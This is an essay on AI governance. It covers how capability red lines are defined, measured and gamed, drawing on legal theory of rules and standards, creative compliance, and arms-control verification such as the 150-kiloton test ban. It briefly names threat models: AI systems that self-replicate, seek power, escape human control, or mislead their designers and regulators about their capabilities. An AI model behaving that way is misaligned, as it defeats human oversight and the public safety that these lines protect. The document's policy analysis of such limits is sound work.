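# Designing capability red lines for AI: measurement, gaming and governance

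## What a capability red line is

A capability red line is a limit, fixed in advance, on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may be able to do. When a system crosses it, someone must stop an activity or refrain from it, either absolutely or until stated safeguards exist. A capability threshold is a broader term for any stated level of AI capability that triggers a prescribed safeguard or decision. That step can be as mild as another round of testing, so many thresholds are not red lines. Drafters are usually concerned about AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control.

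These limits mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A single frontier model can write software, answer questions about virology and operate a computer, and its developers learn much of what it can do only by testing it. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity and record how far it gets. In some evaluations the model works alone, for instance trying to break into a simulated company network. Others measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using only the tools they already have. Every result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, and too little effort can make a capable model look harmless.

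### Origins

Scientists and governance experts met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The meeting produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which 24 people signed, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The statement has five red lines, on autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The deception line protects the other four, because under it no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross those lines. The signatories also asked governments to register models and training runs above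 "certain compute or capability thresholds", but gave no figures for them.

Two months later, 16 companies made their own promises in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung, the Emirati firm G42 and China's Zhipu.ai. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations took the smaller step of agreeing to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

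The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign launched at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, urged governments to go further and reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed 70 organisations and more than 200 individuals as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates. More than 300 people have now signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, which probably made the call easier to sign.

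States have since acted, but more slowly than the campaign asked. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November, France joined five other governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Five weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries for a global framework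 on AI risk and gave them another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### The five parts

Most of the red lines in these documents are one sentence long and can't be enforced as written. An enforceable line specifies five things: whom it covers, what testers measure, what value counts as crossing it, who decides and by what procedure, and what happens if it is crossed. Three examples show how much a one-sentence line leaves open.

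| | No self-replication without approval | No training above a set amount of computation | No meaningful help to a novice making a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Open: developer, operator or both | Anyone who trains a model | Open: developer, operator or both |
| Quantity | Whether the model can copy itself to another machine and run there | Arithmetic operations used in training | Rise in novices' success rate over existing tools |
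| Value | Open: one success, or a success rate | A number | "Meaningful" |
| Procedure and decider | Open: perhaps a trial on isolated computers | Open: perhaps an audit of the developer's records | Open: perhaps a trial with volunteers on harmless stand-in tasks |
| Consequence | Ban, lifted by human approval | Ban | Ban |

The gap in the first row is easy to overlook. The IDAIS signatories began most of their lines with "No AI system should", which assigns the duty to no person or company. The Seoul signatories did name themselves, but their promises cover only "frontier AI", which they defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 can fall outside the definition by 2026 without losing any abilities, and a new model that only matches it would never be covered.

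A red line that uses words like "meaningful" or "substantially" leaves the threshold to be chosen later. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Suppose 5 in 100 novices complete a stand-in task with a search engine, and 10 in 100 complete it with the model. Under the same wording, one official could stop the release because the success rate doubled, while another could allow it because only five more novices in a hundred succeeded.

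Who decides whether a model has crossed a red line matters as much as the threshold itself, and so does the burden of proof. Under the Seoul commitments, each company assesses its own models, with outside input "as appropriate". A later and stricter IDAIS text, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would have developers demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines suggests national regulators plus an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A model with inconclusive test results is allowed if the regulator has to prove a crossing, but blocked if the developer has to prove there will be none. Supporters of the stricter rule admit that it has a drawback. The article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's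 AI policy site, considers whether developers of current language models could prove that their systems will stay within a line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". A regulator who applied that burden literally would ban much of what is now on sale.

### Kinds of threshold

The term "red line" covers limits on different things. A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold limits what the finished model can do when competent people try to draw the capability out. A line on behaviour limits what the model does, whatever its users ask for, while a line on use limits what the people who deploy or operate it may do with it. A risk threshold limits expected harm, which combines the probability of a bad outcome with its severity.

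A red line can limit how people use AI or how an AI system itself behaves. In surveillance, a line on use may forbid the police to run AI over street cameras, even though the software could do the job. A line on behaviour would require an AI agent never to track the neighbours through a webcam, even for a user with a legitimate security worry. *AI red lines*, by members of a World Economic Forum council including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, points out that the two call for different law. Penalties after the fact are usually enough for human misuse, as they are for other human conduct, while limits on a system's behaviour may need design requirements before release.

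Behaviour and capability are harder to separate, and the campaign literature often conflates them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists self-replication among its lines on "AI behaviors", yet its wording would prohibit systems "capable of replicating". The World Economic Forum list instead says systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". A model that could copy itself but never does would break the Global Call's line but not the Forum's. To test behaviour, testers look for any circumstances in which the model misbehaves, and a refusal counts in its favour. To test capability, they need to get past refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

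The pathogen example can be read as a line on behaviour, capability or risk. A developer can meet a behaviour line by training the model to refuse. Refusals are irrelevant to a capability line, which depends on what the model knows and how well it can teach. A risk line also depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, and whether the model runs behind the company's filters or on anyone's laptop. Jackson and colleagues write that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, and that an evaluation reveals whether a capability exists, not how likely or serious the resulting harm would be. That is a real weakness of capability lines. Their advantage is that testers can examine a model before release, while the number of would-be attackers is largely guesswork.

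The computation example uses training effort as a proxy for capability, so strictly speaking it is not a capability line. It is attractive because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no model to test.

Red lines also differ in what happens when they are crossed. Some ban the activity outright, while others require safeguards and let the activity continue once those are in place. The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", which sounds like an outright ban. But one example it gives of a line already in operation is OpenAI's rule to halt further development "until" the company has specified adequate safeguards. That rule is conditional, as is the Seoul promise. An outright ban suits an outcome that no safeguard could make acceptable. A conditional line is easier for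 companies to accept, but it shifts much of the argument from whether a model has crossed the line to whether the safeguards are good enough. Someone therefore has to measure the safeguards too, and if the line doesn't specify the standard they must meet, it doesn't commit anyone to anything definite.

### Three tests of a good line

A red line is *measurable* if two competent testers would reach the same verdict. It is *hard to game* if changing the verdict takes about as much effort as removing the danger. It is *meaningful* if crossing it tracks serious harm and leads someone with the power to intervene to do so. The World Economic Forum group proposed a partly overlapping set of criteria: clarity, obvious unacceptability, and universality across contexts, places and times. The group did not list resistance to gaming as a separate criterion, but it did add that compliance should take far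 more than a simple output filter.

Some red lines are easier to measure than others. The OECD-site article recommends marking one boundary below which conduct is clearly acceptable and another above which it is clearly unacceptable, then working through cases to narrow the grey area between them. According to the article, this should work better for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than for power seeking, where a system that requests more computing power to finish an assigned job looks much like one that is accumulating influence. But the IDAIS line covers both self-replication and self-improvement, and improvement is gradual. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that experts who met in London in December 2025 said any cut-off would be contentious because AI already helps to build better AI.

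Computation does best on measurement, because two auditors with the same records should arrive at nearly the same figure. It does worse on the other two tests. Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, a tension the London participants also raised, so the developer can stay under the limit while the danger is unchanged.

The pathogen line, by contrast, describes something close to the harm itself, and a clear crossing would be hard for a minister or a chief executive to ignore. But the World Economic Forum group singled out advice on weapons of mass destruction as difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the recipient's intent and background knowledge. Two competent teams could recruit different novices, set them different stand-in tasks, and reach different verdicts on the same model.

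## Rules and standards in legal theory

Lawmakers faced the choice between a measurable line and a meaningful one long before AI. Legal theorists call a speed limit of 55 miles per hour a rule and a duty to drive safely a standard. Both are meant to keep roads safe. Two police officers with a radar gun will agree on who broke the speed limit, but the limit also catches careful drivers on empty roads and misses reckless ones who stay under 55 in fog. The duty to drive safely matches the purpose exactly, but the officers may disagree about who violated it. In AI, a cap on training computation is a rule, and a ban on "meaningful" help with a pathogen is a standard.

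### Timing and cost

The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a judge or official gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow treated the level of detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be as simple as a single number or as detailed as a hundred pages of tables.

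Timing determines who has to gather the information needed to decide how much care is right. The lawmaker does that work once when writing a rule, whereas a standard leaves everyone who wants to act, and every judge who later reviews what they did, to estimate the answer. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply. Suppose a rule takes 100 units of work to write and 1 to apply in each case, and a standard takes 10 to write and 10 to apply. For *n* cases the rule takes 100 + *n* units and the standard takes 10 + 10*n*, so both take 110 at ten cases. The standard takes less work below that number (60 units against 105 at five cases), and the rule takes less above it (150 against 510 at fifty).

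A rule produces more mistakes if its numerical threshold is a poor proxy for the real concern, and a standard produces more if the people applying it are careless or biased. The table uses invented figures to add the cost of these mistakes to the same drafting and application costs. In the last two rows, one model in twenty is dangerous, and only clearing a dangerous model counts as a mistake.

| Assumption about mistakes | Cost of rule | Cost of standard | When the rule is cheaper |
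|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 + *n* | 10 + 10*n* | After 10 cases |
| Each costs 50; rule wrong in 1 case in 5, standard in 1 in 10 | 100 + 11*n* | 10 + 15*n* | From the 23rd case |
| Each costs 100; same error rates | 100 + 21*n* | 10 + 20*n* | Never |
| Each costs 10,000; rule misses a quarter of dangerous models, standard misses half | 100 + 126*n* | 10 + 260*n* | From the first case |
| Each costs 10,000; rule misses three quarters, standard misses half | 100 + 376*n* | 10 + 260*n* | Never |

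When missing a single dangerous model would do great harm, the choice between a rule and a standard depends almost entirely on which lets fewer such models through, and drafting costs hardly matter. Nobody has good estimates of those miss rates for AI.

### Too much and too little

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that rules fail to serve their purpose in some cases because they are generalisations. Legislators who set the driving age at sixteen want responsible drivers, but they know that some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars the first group and under-inclusive because it admits the second. Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when drafted can later fail in a case that no one had imagined.

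For Schauer, a generalisation becomes a rule only when it is "entrenched", meaning that people follow it even in cases where it gives the wrong answer. An official who drops it whenever it defeats its purpose is using a rule of thumb. Schauer also describes a middle position, in which the official decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule among the reasons. He treats these as points on a continuum.

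Many voluntary AI commitments sit near the rule-of-thumb end. For example, a developer might promise to pause at a certain test score but keep the right to continue if it concludes that the score is misleading. This reservation has some basis, since test scores sometimes are misleading, but it leaves outsiders with little to rely on because the developer can set the promise aside whenever it disagrees with the score. A binding red line will sometimes stop a harmless model, so a drafter who can't accept that outcome wants a guideline rather than a red line.

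An over-inclusive rule is easier to repair than an under-inclusive one. In Schauer's example of a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule, a manager who lets in a well-behaved guide dog seems to claim less authority than one who extends the rule to bears and pigs, though Schauer warns that this impression depends on which errors of official power one fears more. Similarly, an AI regulator could fairly easily waive a limit for a harmless model above it, but stopping a dangerous model below it would mean imposing a duty that the text does not contain. Drafters who can't get an exact fit should therefore probably err towards covering too much, provided that someone other than the developer grants the waivers.

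### Three qualities of a precise rule

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver divided precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined and generally accepted meaning, accessible if people can apply it without excessive effort, and congruent if it produces the conduct the policymaker wanted.

Diver tried three wordings of a retirement rule for airline pilots. The aim was for pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them.

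- No one may fly after a sixtieth birthday. This is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many fit pilots and may leave some unfit younger ones in the air.
- No one may fly who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". This looks faithful to the aim, but different officials will read it differently.
- No one may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other readings match a listed combination. This is objective and perhaps accurate, but it is laborious to use.

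Candidate red lines for AI follow the same pattern. A computation cap is like the birthday, "meaningful uplift" is like the unreasonable risk, and a set of tests with a cut-off for every combination of scores is like the medical tables.

Adding exceptions or factors doesn't remove the trade-off. If the regulator lets especially robust sixty-year-olds keep flying, someone has to define "robust". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, a weightlifting and running test has little to do with flying, and full medical criteria would require the tables again. A list of factors adds little unless the drafter also says how much weight to give each one. Diver concluded that rulemakers should compare the total social costs and benefits of each wording and choose the best.

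Diver also sketched an experiment that drafters of red lines could copy cheaply. The drafter gives a sample of the rule's future users a set of hypothetical cases and asks for verdicts. How often they agree with one another indicates transparency, how often they agree with the drafter indicates congruence, and the time they take indicates accessibility. Diver considered these measures only expensive proxies for the qualities themselves. Still, a ministry could send twenty invented evaluation reports to ten testing teams before adopting a threshold, to learn whether the teams interpret the threshold's wording the same way.

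Shared understanding can also make a vague phrase precise. Diver observed that if every pilot understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the two wordings would be equally transparent. "Meaningful uplift" might become precise in the same way if testers settled on one kind of trial and one kind of cut-off.

### Discretion and trust

Schauer thought people often overstate how much certainty and predictability rules provide. He put more weight on rules as a way of allocating power. A police officer who may ticket only drivers above 55 miles per hour decides how fast a car was going, while an officer instructed to "ensure safe driving" also decides what safe driving is. In *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*, a comment on Schauer's article, Ruth Gavison (1991) agreed that an important function of rules is to limit power and divide responsibility.

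Kathleen Sullivan drew the same contrast for judges in *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992). A rule ties the judge to a few specified facts, while a standard lets the judge apply the background principle directly to the situation. Whoever writes a standard therefore trusts the person who applies it. Under the Seoul commitments, that person works for the developer, which earns money by releasing its models, so a vague red line constrains the developer very little.

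A precise red line may not constrain a developer much more than a vague standard if the developer writes it. Rules shift power from the people who apply them to the people who write them, so a developer that sets its own numerical threshold still has discretion but exercises it earlier. A precise line still helps because outsiders can read the threshold in advance and object if the developer changes it.

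### The case for principles

The main opposition to precise rules comes from scholars of tax and business regulation, who prefer principles, meaning broadly worded but binding norms. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles: A Theory of Legal Certainty* (2002) that rules give more certainty than principles only when the conduct is simple, stable and of modest economic importance. He expected principles to give more certainty in complex, fast-changing fields involving large sums. Precise rules leave gaps, and companies with enough at stake pay advisers to find them. Lawmakers respond with further rules, which also have gaps. After some years the body of rules is so large that nobody can predict how it will apply to a new scheme.

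Braithwaite had evidence from nursing homes. Australian inspectors who applied 31 broad standards gave more consistent ratings than American inspectors who applied several hundred specific ones, apparently because no inspector can keep hundreds of requirements in mind. Greg Pinder of the Australian Treasury argued similarly in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design* that tax law drafted as principles can be more certain and less complex than detailed black-letter law.

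In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, the sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet (2001) drew on research with Christopher Whelan to describe how companies use gaps in the law, a practice she calls creative compliance. A company follows the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it, and can defend the result as "perfectly legal". It looks for things the law fails to mention, exemptions it can restructure itself to fit, and rigid definitions and thresholds it can stay just outside. The more exact the threshold, the easier it is for a company to work out how to avoid it.

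McBarnet and Whelan's standard example is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. It defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. So a parent would take exactly half the shares, give its bank the other half, and let each appoint half the directors. The parent's directors got two votes each and the bank's got one. The parent ran the company, but the company didn't meet either test for a subsidiary, so its debts stayed out of the parent's accounts. Parliament replaced the definition in 1989 with one based on who actually exercised control.

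Creative compliance is also harder to punish than plain disobedience. An agency has to rebut the company's claim that it complied before it can impose any sanction, and a company that loses in court has lost an argument about the law, so it avoids the stigma of fraud. McBarnet reports that regulators responded by relying more on principles and on the substance of a transaction rather than its form.

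Frontier AI meets all of Braithwaite's conditions. It is complex, changes monthly and involves a great deal of money. But the tax and accounting evidence comes from fields with thousands of cases, specialised courts and agencies that have watched the same firms for decades. Braithwaite thought that principles work best when regulators and firms talk regularly and agree on what the words require. AI regulators have had very little time to reach that agreement, and without it a principle mostly gives the company's lawyers more room to argue over what it means.

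### Should AI red lines be rules?

The argument that they should be rules has four premises.

1. A dangerous model that someone wrongly clears could do very great harm.
2. The harm may be irreversible, so a judge who gives a standard its content afterwards will be too late.
3. The developer is usually the first judge of its own model, and it gains from a favourable verdict.
4. Drafters can write a rule in advance whose mistakes would do less harm than the mistakes people would make under a standard.

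High stakes are a reason to put great effort into getting the line right, but they don't favour either rules or standards. Irreversibility is a reason to decide before release, but officials can apply a standard at that stage too, as medicines regulators do when they assess whether a new drug is safe and effective. An outside judge would also address the problem of companies assessing their own models. Together, the first three premises therefore make a strong case for rules only where no competent authority reviews models before release. Much of the world still lacks such an authority, so the case is strong today, but it would weaken if governments created one.

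The argument depends most on the fourth premise, to which critics have three main objections. One is that developers release only a handful of frontier models a year, and by Kaplow's analysis a standard is cheaper than a rule when cases are rare. This objection is weak here because the harm from one wrongly cleared model could far exceed any cost of drafting.

Fast change is a more serious problem, because a number that separates dangerous from harmless models this year may not do so next year. Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects to technology-specific legislation in general, arguing that lawmakers alarmed by an invention tend to replace long-standing principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) is more moderate, recommending that regulators target uses and impacts, and use technical proxies sparingly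 after weighing the alternatives.

The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that drafters may not know which test results predict real harm. Without that knowledge, they can't write a congruent rule, however carefully they word it. They can still write a transparent one, but it may be worse than having no rule if people take a pass as proof of safety.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, base their recommendations for frontier AI largely on this problem. They recommend that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and governments should urgently build regulators' capacity. The regime should then probably become more rule-based as knowledge improves. They allow that some requirements could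 be rules from the start, and that the right level of detail will differ between requirements.

Their advice depends on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are immature. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, can cope with regulatory uncertainty, and have incentives that diverge from the public interest. They expect regulators to have limited expertise and information, but to be better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If these assumptions fail, they say, an approach that relies more on rules might be better.

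If a government adopts the principles but never hires people to supervise compliance, it will end up with self-assessment, and only the requirements that could already be written as rules are likely to hold. Dangerous-capability thresholds are a plausible candidate for early conversion into rules. If the signatories of the Paris declaration produce their common evaluation framework, regulators could cite it in a rule.

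### What happened to earlier technology rules

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by the Institute for Law & AI, collects cases of technology rules that went wrong. The term "misspecification" comes from AI research, where a system is misspecified if it pursues a measurable stand-in instead of its designers' goal. Likewise, a legal rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose.

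The case closest to AI is the US control on exporting supercomputers. Officials wanted to keep powerful machines away from foreign weapons designers, and in 1991 they defined a supercomputer as one that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up. The government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then raised it three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. By the late 1990s buyers could also link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work. Raising the limit had dealt with faster ordinary computers, but dealing with clusters required measuring a different quantity. The government still kept the old measure until 2006.

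Other lawmakers guessed wrong about which technology would matter. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 for digital tape recorders and excluded computer hard drives from its definition of a digital musical recording. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not apply because the player copied from a hard drive. In the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the superpowers agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit.

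Rules can also fail by covering too much. Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars in 2011, but its definition was so broad that it covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal it and start again.

These cases are weaker evidence for standards than they first appear. Two of the institute's other examples went wrong because their wording was broad. The 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act banned "any technology, product, service, device" designed mainly to break copy protection. Its drafters had physical black boxes in mind, but it ended up restricting the publication of computer code. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punished access to a computer "without authorization", which, read literally, made it a crime to share a password with a spouse. The cases also don't show how often rules fail. The institute picked them to illustrate the problem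 and acknowledges that it did not compare them in depth with rules in other fields.

The institute advises lawmakers to avoid proxies where possible, state a rule's purpose in its text, review whether the rule still works, and let agencies update it quickly. It cites the US ban on contracts "in restraint of trade" as a law that doesn't use a proxy. That ban works only because courts have spent more than a century deciding what it means, and few people would want to settle the meaning of a biological-weapons threshold that way. For AI, the institute accepts that some measure of computation is almost certainly needed to decide which models to regulate, but it expects any such threshold to become both over- and under-inclusive soon after it takes effect.

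### Hybrid forms

Lawmakers can combine the two forms, and three combinations are common. Each repairs a different defect of a plain rule.

A rebuttable presumption deals with over-inclusion. The law sets a precise trigger and treats anything beyond it as dangerous unless the developer proves otherwise, roughly as the EU's AI Act does with training computation. A regulator could presume that a model is too dangerous to release if more than 20 in 100 novices complete a stand-in task with its help, and let the developer show that the task was unrepresentative. Crossing the threshold would put the burden of proof on the developer, and the rest would be left to human judgement. Schauer believed that many legal rules already work this way, with force that is "presumptive but non-conclusive". Diver's problem with exceptions still applies, however, because the law has to say what evidence is enough.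 If it says only "satisfactory evidence", developers and regulators will negotiate over what that means. A presumption also doesn't cover dangerous models below the trigger, unless the regulator may designate them individually.

To address evasion, a legislature can keep the precise rule and add a purpose clause, which is a binding statement of the rule's aim with an instruction to read every provision in that light. For a capability threshold, the clause might require officials to disregard any arrangement whose main effect is to lower the measured result without lowering the danger. The general anti-avoidance rule in tax law is a strong version, and McBarnet describes "super-principles" of this type that override literal compliance. Braithwaite's preferred design goes further, making the principle binding and the detailed rules only illustrations of it.

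Adding a purpose clause sacrifices some of the certainty that made the rule attractive. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes anti-abuse provisions as notoriously hard to apply, especially where the underlying law is full of detailed rules, but arguably essential to public trust in the system. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach...* notes that uncertain regulations are criticised for failing to tell people what the law requires, and that legislatures should define crimes precisely. It adds that even the most specific rules have borderline cases. One compromise would let a regulator rely on the purpose clause to delay or refuse a release, but reserve criminal penalties for breaches of the numerical threshold. The Institute for Law & AI found little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses change behaviour, although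 courts have relied on them in important decisions.

Delegation deals with obsolescence by having the statute set out the danger and the consequence while an agency sets the number and revises it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, took this form. It set a provisional computation threshold for reporting and directed the Commerce Department to write the lasting definition. Agencies can be slow, because US law normally requires public consultation on a new rule and then a 30-day wait, but they can also move fast when they want to. After Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to fit under the export limits of October 2022, the Commerce Department announced tighter limits in October 2023 and brought them into force in less than a week.

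An agency with delegated power to change a threshold within a week could loosen it under pressure from the companies it regulates or from its own government. A legislature worried about this could let the agency tighten the threshold immediately but require published evidence and a waiting period before loosening it.

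## What arms control shows about numerical thresholds

Governments have written technical limits into arms agreements since the early 1970s, long enough to show how thresholds hold up through disputes, new technology and changes of government. Four of the five cases here use numerical thresholds, and the fifth, the ban on biological weapons, does not.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

US President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

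According to Timerbaev's *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a memoir by one of the Soviet negotiators, the delegations printed the treaty with a blank space where the threshold would go, for the two leaders to fill in. The Soviet weapons agencies had wanted a sliding quota, with one or two tests above a megaton, three or four at 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. The Soviet delegation dropped the idea, partly because such a complex scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

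Accounts of the final bargaining differ. Timerbaev recorded an American official's recollection that the US military wanted 600 kilotons, that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister settled on 200, and that Nixon then proposed 150 at the summit. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) write that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, that Nixon opened at 100, and that Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower.

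Nobody in either account derived the 150-kiloton limit from a level of danger. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans most likely chose it because it hardly affected their weapons programme and removed a possible Soviet advantage. The Soviet Union had a remote Arctic test site, whereas large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas. The limit took effect only on 31 March 1976, and the United States used the time before then to test new warheads at two to seven times the threshold.

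Each side had to measure the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists recorded the first waves to arrive, called P waves, calculated a magnitude *m* from their amplitude, and converted it into a yield *Y* in kilotons with the formula

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *a* and *b* are constants estimated from explosions of known yield. Solving for the yield gives *Y* = 10^((*m* − *a*)/*b*), so a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. The United States kept its constants secret, but *b* = 0.75 will do as an illustration. An error of 0.2 in magnitude then multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be 277.

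Geology caused errors of this size. The Americans had estimated their constants from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained in 1988 that the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cooler, so an identical explosion there sends out a stronger signal. American officials had seen the same effect in Alaska in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test. With *b* = 0.75, that is an error of about 0.43 in magnitude. Analysts can subtract a correction for each site, but the right correction is hard to know without data from explosions there.

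From April 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied exceeding the limit. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. If the true bias was 0.4 and analysts subtracted 0.2, every Soviet test at the legal limit would still have looked like 277 kilotons. The panel had accepted more false accusations to reduce the risk of missing a violation, and between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

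Seismological evidence pointed against the Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit that the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated as fact. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* used surface waves to calibrate the P-wave estimates and confirmed that they had a large bias. Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed mistaken yield estimates for incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. Even with the best correction, the estimates for a few Soviet tests were above the limit, but van der Vink and Paine report that random scatter would produce such readings even if every test had complied.

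American officials also confused measurement error with room to cheat. Yield estimates from P-waves were accurate to about a factor of two, so 95 in 100 estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and was just as likely to be measured at 600 or more. If the errors were independent, two such tests would both be measured at 150 or less about once in 1,600 times. A country that cheats can't choose the direction of a random error, but it can exploit a constant bias every time if it knows about it.

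President Reagan demanded an on-site method of measuring yield. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the end. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans use the method on a US test. The cables gave 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently a US violation, while the Soviet news agency reported that distant seismic stations had measured 140. The cable readings exceeded the threshold by less than the method's stated error of 30 percent, and the American negotiator declared that the test was clearly below the threshold.

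The verification protocol that took effect with the treaty in December 1990 has three features that apply to any measured limit.

- Checking starts far below the limit. The other side may inspect the site of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and may measure the yield itself above 50.
- Explosions within a two-kilometre circle and a tenth of a second of each other count as one test, so nobody can split a large explosion into several legal ones.
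- If a test has an unusual layout, the other side may demand a standard test for comparison.

The original treaty had provided for the two countries to exchange data on past explosions at each site, which would have reduced the bias. The exchange depended on ratification, which Washington put off, so it didn't happen until 1988. Van der Vink and Paine believe the delay was deliberate, because the agencies that judged whether the treaty was verifiable opposed further limits on testing. This is a participant's view, since Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But their account of the half-sized correction doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

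The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force, and the United States stopped testing in 1992. The two countries therefore had almost no large explosions to measure with the methods they had spent years perfecting.

### Kilograms, percentages and breakout time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It plans inspections around a "significant quantity", which its glossary defines as roughly the amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). For uranium below 20 percent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the uranium needs further enrichment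 first.

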